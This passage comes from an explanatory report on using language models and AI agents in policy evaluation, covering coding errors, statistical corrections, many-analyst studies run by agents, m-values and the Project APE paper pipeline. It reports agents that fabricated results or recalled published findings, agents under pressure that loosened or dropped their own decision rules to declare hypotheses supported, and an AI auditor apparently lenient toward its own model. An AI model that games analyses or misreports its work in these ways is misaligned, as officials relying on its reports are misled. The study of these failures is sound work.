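| Llama-3.2-1B (a very small model) | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The best models did much better than random labels but still led to a wrong conclusion in nearly a third of cases. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a correct significant result, the estimated effect size was off by 40% on average. In one essay-coding task, some cases scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure (weighted F1) and still produced wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when errors cluster in one of the groups being compared, as in the audit example.

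An analyst who wanted a particular answer could usually get it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Trying different analyses until one is significant is known as p-hacking. Analysts can also do this with statistical models, but here they do it earlier, while producing the data. A reader who sees only the final prompt cannot tell how many others the analyst tried.

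These error rates need qualification. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as the truth, after removing texts on which the human coders disagreed. They also counted a conclusion as wrong whenever it crossed the threshold for significance, even if the estimate had barely changed, and errors were most common close to that threshold. Small changes near the threshold less easily explain the cases where an effect reversed direction. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes. In this test, though, the gains from using larger models diminished with size. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) cut the Llama models' risk of a wrong conclusion by only five percentage points.

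### Using people's codes to correct the machine's

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general correction. The analyst takes the model's result for the full set of documents and subtracts the model's average error, measured on a hand-coded random sample. In the ministry's sample of 400, the model flags 56 documents (14%) and people find 20 failures (5%), so the model overstates the rate by nine percentage points. Subtracting nine points from the model's 14% for the full set leaves 5%.

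The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the model works or why it errs. It also extends to averages and regression coefficients, so an analyst can use it to study both how common failure is and what predicts it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ready-made software for this kind of correction.

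However, the correction cannot make a mediocre model informative. If the ministry used only the 400 hand-coded documents, its estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points either way. Basic prediction-powered inference would widen the margin to about 3 points, because it adds noise from the model's errors. A later version, which gives the model's codes less weight when they are less informative, would bring the margin to about 1.9 points. In this example, machine-coding 10,000 documents adds little to hand-coding 400. If the model's specificity were 99% instead of 90%, the margin would fall to about 1.2 points.

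Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern. False positives fell to around 10% with only 100 human labels, but stayed at 30% or more when human and machine labels were mixed without a correction. Two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference cut false positives sharply, but they missed far more true effects, by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing. A government deciding whether to scrap a programme might consider missing a real benefit as serious as finding a false one. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of error was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used the models.

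### Committing to an analysis before the model exists

A statistical correction does not stop an analyst from trying twenty prompts and reporting the best one. The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, so they cannot try out their analysis first. But an analyst using a language model can try out prompts before preregistering, because the documents and the model are both available from the start.

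Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose to restore the protection by having researchers commit to running the analysis on a model that has not yet been released. The researcher chooses the prompt and other settings using current models, then publishes them with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts is the one from the first eligible model released afterwards. A prompt that happens to bias one model towards the desired answer often does not bias the next model in the same way.

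The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with a known answer. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Presumably none were, since the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in food diaries from 100 pairs of consecutive days. The later day should have fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and looked for false effects, defined as judging at least 3% of the reviews to be AI-written or the later day to be lower in calories in at least 53% of the pairs. Of the 23 false effects in the first task that they could follow up, 17 (74%) disappeared with the next model. In the second task, 32 of 44 (73%) did.

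The researchers also preregistered their own study, on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven false effects found on the previous model did not recur. Over the period they studied, the median wait from a random preregistration date to the next eligible model was about ten days, a delay many ministries could accept.

The evidence is still weak. With 100 diary pairs, a result of 53% could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, statistical significance would require 59%, which only two of the 44 false effects reached. Some of the others may have disappeared because they were mostly noise. Preregistration also does not prevent honest errors. If the next model has 90% specificity, it will still measure a true rate of 5% as 14%, and the ministry will still need people to code a sample.

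### A missing study leaves no trace

When a model miscodes a study in an evidence review, the study stays in the table with its reference, so a sceptical reader can open it and find the mistake. If the model wrongly drops the study during screening, the table has no row to check, and the corrections described above do not help unless people also sample the studies that the model rejected.

The relevant measure is recall (also called sensitivity), the share of relevant studies that screening keeps. Accuracy is almost useless here. If 100 of 10,000 search results are relevant, a program that rejects everything is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. At 90% recall, the review misses ten relevant studies. If those ten are random, its estimates become somewhat less precise. But if the model tends to drop studies that have vague abstracts or found no effect, the remaining evidence will be biased,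 as a review of phone bans would be without the Swedish study.

Checking the rejected studies takes a lot of work. If ten of 9,000 rejected studies are relevant, someone who reads a random 500 has a better than even chance of finding none of the ten, and may wrongly conclude that the screen missed nothing. A quicker test is to list some relevant studies in advance and check whether the screen keeps them, although well-known studies may be easier for a model to recognise.

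Automated tools can also miss material within a document. After the Stockholm team improved its conversion of PDF files into text, partly by extracting tables and figures separately, the average number of summaries per document rose from 21 to 35. Someone reading only the earlier summaries could not have known how much was missing.

### Relevance and strength

A study that passes screening may still be weak evidence. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, makes Policy Atlas, a tool for finding research on what works. At first, the tool used a language model to give each document a single rating out of five stars. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the ratings were inconsistent and that users could not tell how the tool produced them.

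The current version assesses relevance and strength of evidence separately. GPT-4.1-mini screens each document for relevance using its title and abstract, while GPT-5.2 classifies the type of evidence. Fixed rules then turn that type into a score, from one star for expert opinion to five for a systematic review, with a penalty for causal studies that have small samples. For a minister thinking about phones in schools, a head teacher's opinion piece on phone bans is relevant but weak evidence, while a systematic review of laptop use at universities is strong but mostly irrelevant. A combined score could rate the two equally, and the minister would not know which problem each one had.

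The separation makes mistakes easier to see but does not prevent them. GPT-5.2 chose the right category for 69 of 90 documents that people had labelled (76.7%). Nesta picked the model because it scored highest on those 90 documents, so its accuracy on new ones may be somewhat lower. The category also reflects only how strong a type of study usually is, and a badly run trial can have a similar abstract to a good one.

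Policy Atlas also rates groups of similar policies by their highest qualifying score, so one opinion piece misfiled as a systematic review could raise the whole group's rating. Nesta limits this risk by ignoring categories in which the model has low confidence and by capping the score when a group has only one study. The tool also shows users the model's reason for each category so they can disagree with it. Users cannot challenge the first model's rejection of relevant documents in this way, and Nesta gives no recall figure for that step.

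## How many defensible answers one dataset can give

Even if the search missed no studies, the coding contained no errors, and everyone agrees on the dataset, the analyst still has to choose how to analyze it, from which schools to include to which statistical model to use. Five decisions with three reasonable options each give 243 possible analyses, which may not all produce the same result.

A path is defensible if a competent researcher could justify it as a reasonable way to answer the question, even if others would choose differently. In a study of phone bans, an analyst could leave out schools that closed for part of the pandemic, or keep them and adjust for the closures, but treating a missing test as a score of zero would be an error. A result that appears on only a few defensible paths is not robust.

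Published articles often leave out some of the choices made in the analysis. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked two agents to reproduce a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy from its published methods alone. The article did not explain how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in a 1996 income variable, or how to sort education levels into three groups. The agents had to guess, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents. Claude Code matched the direction and significance of 69% of the published estimates, and Codex matched 78%. With the original code, both reproduced the estimates exactly.

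### What human teams did with the same data

In a many-analyst study, independent teams receive the same data and the same question. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) attributes such differences to reasonable decisions that add up, rather than to mistakes or lack of skill.

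Researchers disagree about how much the teams' opinions affected their results. In the original studies, teams' stated prior beliefs had little association with their findings. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the immigration data and concluded that views on immigration predicted which models the teams chose and what they reported.

A minister who commissions one analysis normally sees only one of the defensible results the data could give. Governments have had little chance to see the others, because a many-analyst study takes months or years to organise.

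### Thousands of machine analyses

Bertran and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand (the exact quantity to estimate), so that agents could not disagree just by measuring different things. The first of the three hypotheses was the earlier one about referees. The second, tested on data from a randomised trial, was that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer. The third was that Americans who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology.

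The researchers used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. They gave each agent one of five personas, or sets of instructions about how to approach the work. In the first the agent was neutral, in the second it expected the hypothesis to be false, and in the third it expected the hypothesis to be true. The fourth told the agent to look for the most supportive analysis it could justify, and the fifth pressed it to find support by almost any means.

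Some agents in the pilot had invented their results, and others had recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data. A separate AI auditor therefore read the full record of every run, and 3,303 of the 4,946 passed. Estimates for the television question still ranged from negative to positive among the runs that passed.

The instructions made a large difference. Agents under the most pressure declared the hypothesis supported more often than sceptical agents did, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. The larger gap came from a randomised trial, the design that governments tend to trust most. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but an analyst still has to decide how to handle extreme values, what to adjust for and how to calculate the margin of error. The researchers suggest that the gap varied because the underlying effects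 differed in strength.

The auditor rejected 53% to 57% of the runs by agents told to seek support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, and it rejected fewer of that model's runs than of any other's. Either those runs were better or the model judged work like its own more leniently.

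Expecting the hypothesis to be true or false shifted the results only modestly. This suggests that a ministry should worry more about an official who asks for supporting evidence than about one who only mentions an opinion.

### Whether a stated belief is enough

A July 2026 study by the researchers who developed Agentic Bootstrap, a method described below, found a much larger effect of belief. They had Claude Code agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, study immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent was given one of two opposing beliefs about its question and told to analyse the data rigorously. No agent was told to search for a particular answer.

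Agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposite conclusions. On immigration, the gap between their estimated effects was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views, among 42 of the teams in the earlier many-analyst study. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which should remove any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap persisted, so at least part of it came from the beliefs rather than the data.

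Most of these analyses passed review. Codex, running GPT-5.4, found no major error in 86% of the final reports. Human experts with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 reports, with three experts per report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. Two reports with opposite conclusions could both pass because reviewers judged whether each analysis was defensible, not whether it was typical.

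Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the same immigration question and found that a stated belief had no clear effect on their conclusions. They used newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and ran each agent 20 times with and 20 times without a stated belief that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in five runs with the belief and two without it, and Codex did so in four and three. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, although 20 runs would also be too few to detect a moderate effect.

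The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. The July study compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. The July study also required each agent to fit 100 models over ten rounds, reminded it of its perspective in every round, and made it choose one model as its main finding. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents decided for themselves how many models to fit and based their verdict on all of them. A belief can influence the answer more when an agent has to pick one result out of a hundred.

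Picking that result is selection, while exploration comes earlier and determines which paths the agent tries. The July study measured exploration by how far the average estimates of opposing agents moved apart between the first and tenth rounds, and selection by how much further apart they moved when each agent chose its main finding.

Exploration mattered because the agents' choice of immigration measure affected their results. Models that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) tended to show that immigration reduces support for welfare, while models that used the flow of new arrivals tended to show the opposite. Agents with a favourable view of immigration had about twice the odds of using a flow measure. Making an agent report everything it tried would prevent it from selecting which results to report, but the full list could still be skewed towards its belief.

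Some of the disagreement may arise because the stock and flow models answer different questions. A town where many residents were born abroad decades ago is in a different position from one with many recent arrivals, and support for welfare might fall in one and rise in the other. If so, a minister who asked about "immigration" would need to ask a more precise question. But opposing agents still produced different estimates when the researchers told every agent to use the stock measure and one combined welfare score, so the choice of measure does not explain all of the disagreement.

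### Pressure at the point of interpretation

A user can also ask outright for a particular answer. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) examines how the two agents respond to pressure for significant results. Bertran and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can adapt their conclusions to what a researcher seems to want.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that such pressure changed Claude Code's verdicts more than its estimates. When told to choose, from several defensible approaches, the result that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error. Codex barely changed under the same instruction, going from three supportive verdicts to five.

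Claude Code had left out the rule that would have tied its verdict to its estimates. An official who read only the summary would see a finding that most of the agent's own estimates did not support. In the earlier test of stated beliefs, one Claude Code run had loosened its rule rather than omitting it. In the corresponding run without the belief, the rule required significant results for four of six welfare questions and for three of ten further checks. The rule in the run with the belief required one significant result on a combined scale and four estimates in the expected direction. That run reported support with a p-value of exactly 0.050, and would have failed the stricter rule.

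Bertran and colleagues found that pressuring agents changed the statistics they reported as well as their verdicts. On two of the three datasets, agents told to seek support reported noticeably lower p-values. A reader who notices slanted wording therefore cannot assume that the tables are still sound.

### A hundred tests of a policy that does nothing

Simple arithmetic shows how easily p-hacking can produce a significant result for a useless policy. At the usual 5% level, one test of such a policy has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that 100 independent tests all find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The chance of at least one significant result is therefore

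1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or 99.4%.

An agent that fits 100 models to the same data is less likely to get at least one false positive than the formula implies, because the formula assumes independent tests and these models use mostly the same pupils and scores. If the schools that adopted phone pouches happened to have an unusually able group of pupils one year, nearly every model that includes that year will show a gain, whereas perhaps none would in a dataset without that accident. False positives therefore tend to occur together, and more datasets have none than if the tests were independent.

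If the 100 models varied only as much as ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all 100 were identical, it would be 5%. The risk rises when the analyst can also switch between outcomes, because results for test scores, attendance and reports of bullying are less closely correlated than results from two models of the same scores.

Models that share data can also agree because the data are unrepresentative. The able group of pupils would push most of the estimates in the same direction, and the false gain would look robust. An analyst would need data from other schools or other years to discover that the gain was due to chance.

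### The m-value

A p-value does not reveal how many other paths were available. It takes one path as given and asks how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme in new samples, if there were no real effect. The researchers behind the July study propose a companion measure, the m-value (short for multiverse value), which keeps the data fixed and varies the path. It is the probability that a defensible path would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The two-sided version is

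m = 2 × the smaller of (share of paths with a result at or below the reported one) and (share of paths with a result at or above it).

Suppose a ministry reports that phone bans raised scores by two percentile points, and a checker samples 1,000 defensible analyses of the same data. Thirty of them give a gain of two points or more. This is the smaller share, 3%, and m is twice that, or 0.06. If the ministry had committed beforehand to looking only for gains, the checker could use the one-sided version, 0.03. Both values place the claim near the edge of what the data can support, but neither is the probability that the policy works.

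Sampling the paths adds uncertainty. With 1,000 independent paths, an estimate of 0.06 has a margin of error of about 0.02. Paths from the same agent resemble each other, so the real margin would be wider.

Agentic Bootstrap obtains the sample by first having an AI model write personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one. Many separate agents then analyse the data under each persona, and software records every statistical model they fit, including those they discard. An AI reviewer removes the statistical models with major errors, and a checker compares the reported claim with the distribution formed by the rest.

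For the immigration question, 60 agents fitted about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed review. About 71% gave negative estimates. The researchers expressed each result as a Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, which is conventionally significant below −1.96 or above 1.96. The middle 95% of results ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same survey could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. In effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. Here the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than survey sampling did, but a published margin of error normally covers only sampling uncertainty.

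The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 results from the 42 human teams. One analysis had a Z-statistic of −12.2, which looks overwhelming, but its m-value was 0.03. Of the human results, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' distribution. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. They also point out that 40% of the significant human results had m-values that low, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. This second comparison adds little evidence, because any result outside the range from −5.3 to 2.9 is already significant, and dropping the non-significant results therefore raises both percentages.

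### Whose paths count

The m-value depends on which paths the agents try. If people and agents tend to choose different paths, an honest human analysis may look extreme. *AI "Errors"* (2026) compared AI models with 164 human teams given the same research tasks. The AI models used a narrow set of analysis paths, so their estimates varied much less than the teams' did. On complex tasks, their estimates also differed systematically from the human ones, mainly because of the statistical models they chose. Serafin Grundl also found wider tails in human economists' estimates than in agents', though the medians were similar, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026).

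A wider spread in the human results could alone explain why 13.5% of them fell outside the agents' 95% range. If human and agent results followed bell curves with the same centre, and the human spread was 30% wider, about 13% of human results would fall outside that range without any selective reporting. The researchers gave some agents opposing beliefs, which should have widened the agents' range, but nobody has shown that it became as wide as the range of honest human results.

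Alizadeh and colleagues' results show how much the choice of agent can matter. Each team or run counts equally in the percentages below.

| Who analysed the immigration data | Models fitted | Significantly negative | Not significant | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 Codex runs (GPT-5.5) | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |
| 20 Claude Code runs (Opus 4.7) | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |

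Suppose someone reports a positive effect that is only just significant. Doubling the last column gives an m-value of about 0.39 when the effect is compared with the human teams' results, 0.32 with Codex's, and 0.08 with Claude Code's. The claim would seem ordinary compared with the results from the human teams or Codex, but suspicious compared with those from Claude Code.

The agents in that study made some of the same choices consistently. All of their models adjusted for national income per person, which only 8% of the human teams' models did. If immigration affects national income, this adjustment may remove part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure. Both agents also left out six eastern European countries that some human teams had included. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a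 similar tendency on a small scale. The post's author gave Claude Code an old experiment and asked it, with little guidance, to vary the key analytic decisions. The agent varied the statistical model, which is only one part of the analysis.

Agentic Bootstrap offers a partial answer. Its distribution was rebuilt using Codex and GPT-5.4, and the two versions agreed on whether a human result's m-value was below 0.05 in 93% of cases. About 80% of the human results came from types of statistical model that the agents had also used. Instructions can also broaden the range of analyses that agents try. The agents in the July study did include eastern European countries when they were told to vary the sample. But the m-value then depends partly on who writes the instructions, and two agents that learned from similar text may overlook the same analyses. Agentic Bootstrap recommends that anyone reporting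 an m-value also report the procedure that produced it.

Even if agents chose paths exactly as people do, the best analysis might still be a rare one. Suppose most paths take the dates of phone bans from a survey in which many head teachers misremember the year, while one analyst obtains the supplier's sales records, as Allcott and colleagues did for their study of pouches. Wrong dates mix schools with and without a ban, which tends to shrink the estimated effect. The analyst with accurate dates may therefore find a larger effect and receive a low m-value despite using better data.

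The review step does not solve this, because it only removes models with serious errors. A barely acceptable model still counts as much as an excellent one, and a type of model that agents try often counts more than one they try rarely. An AI reviewer may also favor the same choices as the agents. In Grundl's comparison, AI reviewers ranked the work of every agent above that of the human economists. That ranking may be correct, but a ministry would want human experts to confirm it before letting an AI reviewer decide which paths are defensible.

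A low m-value is therefore a better reason to question a claim than to reject it. The analyst with the sales records can explain in two sentences why the unusual path is better. An analyst who tried a hundred paths and kept the most convenient one will find it harder to defend that choice, though a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any choice.

### Disagreement for a hundred dollars

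Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that cheap analysis makes it easier to search for a preferred answer, but they argue that it also makes disagreement visible. Agentic Bootstrap makes the same two points. In the July study, one agent's run of about 100 models cost $1.68, and all 60 runs for the immigration question cost about $100. Human many-analyst studies need dozens of research teams. For about $100, a ministry could see how much its estimate depends on analytical choices before the minister announces it.

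Agents can also test how much a published analysis left unspecified. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in the missing details. The new estimates clustered around the original, so the undocumented choices had hardly mattered. If the estimates had scattered, the researchers could have identified which missing details were responsible. Human teams could do this too, but governments are unlikely to hire 30 of them for such a check.

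The reply is convincing for an organisation that wants to know how fragile its evidence is, but less so for one that wants to win an argument, because it can run the same search for $1.68 and publish only the result it likes. An outsider could respond with a rival set of analyses, but not if the data are confidential. The published price also leaves out the time experts need to judge whether the agents' analysis paths make sense.

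How much readers can see of an analysis depends on the records the analyst keeps and releases (covered in a later section). A list of the main choices may not be enough. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, 15 major choices explained 16% of the variation in Codex's estimates but only 0.2% of the variation in Claude Code's, where small details of data preparation and programming seem to have mattered more. The final code would record those details, but not the search that led to it. Each agent in the July study had to write a clean script containing only its chosen model, so rerunning the script would reproduce the reported number exactly but reveal nothing about the other 99 models.

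## Which policy questions get studied when evaluation is automated

Source checks, reproduction and robustness tests apply to one study at a time. A ministry also relies on the whole body of studies, which can mislead even if every study in it is sound. For example, there might be forty good evaluations of minimum wages and none of prison education. Automation could change which topics get studied, because an AI system that carries out a whole evaluation can also choose the question.

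### How Project APE produces a paper

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott's Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), an experiment in which AI agents write complete economics papers on the effects of real policies.

A person starts the process. In February 2026, the settings included the policy area, the statistical method, whether to use modern or historical data, and how much risk to take with the idea, according to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). Whoever picks the area and the method narrows the question, although in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) the economist Scott Cunningham describes the papers as written with no human guidance.

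Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proposes research questions, and other models rank them. The agent then fetches data through public interfaces. According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, it moves to a different question if the data are unavailable, a rule meant to stop it from inventing figures. The agent commits its research plan to a time-stamped record before the analysis, according to SourcePulse's *ape-papers*. It then writes the code, estimates the effect and drafts the paper.

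The draft goes through six stages: checks by "advisor" models, a check of any theory, a review of the exhibits, a review of the prose, simulated referee reports, and revision. Separate integrity checks scan the code for fabricated data and rerun the analysis.

Papers then enter a tournament against each other and against articles from leading economics journals. A language model compares two papers, which aren't labelled as AI-written or human-written, and picks the better one. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. The lab instructs the model to reward novel questions and credible methods, even when a policy had no measurable effect. By April the judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the lab chose partly because a model may favour text written by models from the same company. A paper that fails an integrity check receives extra losses.

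The archive grew from 264 papers on 12 February 2026 to 1,000 by 13 April. As of 12 February, AI papers had won 3.5% of their matches against human papers. In early March Cunningham put the figure between 4.7% and 7.6%, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of his newsletter. The lab changed the judge model between February and April, so a change in the win rate need not mean that the papers changed.

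A win rate also doesn't measure how often the papers contain errors. In February the lab was still only planning to have people evaluate the papers and count errors, once it had 1,000 papers. Cunningham used GPT-4o to check 651 of them for p-hacking and reported finding some. He later retracted the claim because rounding had produced the pattern, so the confirmed error was in his check. The lab warns that nobody has peer-reviewed the papers and that they "should not be used for evidence-based policy making" (quoted in the catalogue entry *Project APE*, 2026).

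### Familiar subjects and the agents' scores

In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) used the APE tournament to test whether agents write better papers on subjects that economists have already studied heavily. If they do, automation will add the most usable evidence where there is already plenty.

He collected 1.67 million English-language economics abstracts published since 2000. A language program turned each abstract, including those of the APE papers, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that abstracts on similar subjects have similar lists. He then found the 100 nearest neighbours of each abstract and calculated its literature support:

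support = average over the 100 neighbours of exp((similarity − 1) ÷ τ)

Two abstracts with identical lists have a similarity of 1, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as similarity drops. At Zampa's main setting, τ = 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds 0.05. A paper on minimum wages and employment would probably score high, because many earlier abstracts closely resemble it.

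Zampa compared support with two tournament ratings. The first is Elo, which is used in chess. The second is a conservative score, which is a paper's estimated quality minus three times the uncertainty of that estimate. He adjusted for the number of matches each paper had played and the share of them against AI papers. The table gives the change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation in support, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

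| Papers | Change in Elo | Change in conservative score |
|---|---|---|
| 928 written by AI | +45.0 (6.9 to 83.1) | +1.20 (0.15 to 2.26) |
| 41 written by people | +10.8 (−34.3 to 56.0) | +0.27 (−0.74 to 1.28) |

AI papers on more familiar subjects were rated higher, but only modestly. On the usual chess scale, 45 points raise the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. The human papers averaged 1,743 points and the AI papers 1,263. This 480-point gap implies that a typical AI paper would beat a typical human one about 6% of the time, close to the win rates the project reported. Moving to a more familiar subject would close less than a tenth of the gap.

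For human papers, support did not significantly predict the score. This is only weak evidence that people and agents differ, because the interval for the human papers includes 45, the estimate for the AI papers. Zampa tested the difference directly and found it significant for the conservative score but not for Elo. The human papers also come from top journals, which had already rejected most submissions. If people also write weaker papers on unfamiliar subjects, many of those papers would have been rejected and so left out of the comparison.

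The judge may also contribute to the link. A model trained on thousands of minimum-wage papers might score another one higher than an equally good paper on an obscure subject. Zampa argues that such a preference should also raise the scores of human-written papers on familiar subjects, but with 41 papers he could easily have missed the effect. The judge's instructions to reward novelty should work against the preference, if the model can follow them. James Zou, who studies AI reviewing, said in Stanford HAI's *AI's growing role as scientific peer reviewer* that AI is strongest at catching checkable inconsistencies and weaker at judging novelty or significance.

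*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges of economics papers. The models favoured prestigious institutions and well-known economists even when the content was identical, according to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute. Those models are now old. The APE judge may also have seen some of the published papers, or earlier drafts of them, during its training, which could inflate the scores of the human-written papers. Zampa suggests having people judge some of the papers, which would help to separate the agents' ability from the judge's biases.

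### Two questions without a template

The tournament does not show what happens when an agent has to work on a hard question and cannot choose another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this, but for AI research rather than policy.

In one study, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers. One question was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of prediction model, and the other concerned the personas that language models adopt. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

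The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had made predictions beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

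The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own. They tested the most ambitious ones on small or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled on weaker claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

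Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had a similar outcome, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

Estimating the effect of a state law with public data follows a template more closely than either of these tasks, so agents may do better at it. The result is more relevant to policy questions that don't yet have a suitable method. Given such a question, an agent might write a competent paper that answers an easier question than the one the ministry asked.

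### Does automation skew the evidence?

Critics could argue that automation will shift policy evidence towards questions that can be studied with public data and standard methods. This argument depends on claims about data, methods and quality, and on the claim that the extra papers produced through automation will change what governments know or pay attention to.

The claim about data is true of Project APE by design, because no one collects data for an individual paper and an agent drops any question for which it cannot find data. Without the supplier's sales records, an APE agent could not have done the study of phone pouches by Allcott and colleagues. It might have studied the effect of state phone laws instead, since their dates are public. SourcePulse's example data sources are all American, so countries with poor public statistics may get few automated evaluations.

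But the limit comes from how the lab built the system. A finance ministry could run an agent on confidential tax records inside its own network and study questions that outside researchers cannot. According to Personal Learnings, a panel of economists discussed ways to do this kind of work, including running models on local computers and using synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones).

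The claim about methods has stronger numerical support. *AI One-Shot Papers* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) examined 592 APE papers. Of these, 64.2% named as their method difference-in-differences or the closely related event study, which tracks outcomes before and after a change. Another 20% used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as an income limit for a benefit. On a broader count, nearly 74% of the APE papers mentioned difference-in-differences at least three times, whereas about 35% of comparable working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research mentioned it.

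The choice of method affects which policies get studied. Difference-in-differences, for example, does not suit policies that start everywhere at once, such as Britain's carbon tax. Goldsmith-Pinkham points out that the method also looks more mechanical than it is. An agent can run the calculation and still misjudge whether the comparison group is fair.

His figures do not show how much of this concentration comes from the agents. In February, people could choose the method, so some of the concentration may reflect what they asked for. The comparison group is also broader, because many economists who write working papers are not evaluating a policy.

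Zampa's estimate is small and offers only suggestive evidence for the claim about quality. Kirgis and colleagues add a plausible mechanism, an early retreat from ambitious ideas, but their evidence comes from another field.

The remaining claim, that a shift toward public data does harm, is the hardest to establish. Suppose a country has 100 evaluations, 40 of them based on public data, and agents add 900 more, all based on public data. The share based on public data rises from 40% to 94%, but the other 60 studies still exist, and a minister who needs one of them is no worse off. The new papers do harm only if they take money or attention away from studies that don't rely on public data.

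Zampa worries that if institutions cut junior research posts because agents produce more papers, fewer people will learn to do original work, though he adds that his results do not establish this. In a scenario that Cunningham calls "fan fiction", journal submissions rise about fivefold while the number of referees stays the same. He worries that an expensive study of a neglected policy would then have to compete for readers' attention with hundreds of cheap ones.

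In early 2026 automation had not yet spread far enough to change which policy questions get studied across the social sciences. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which 81% had tried chatbots for research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Anthropic sells a coding agent. The share of adopters may well have risen since the survey.

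### Compared with no evaluation at all

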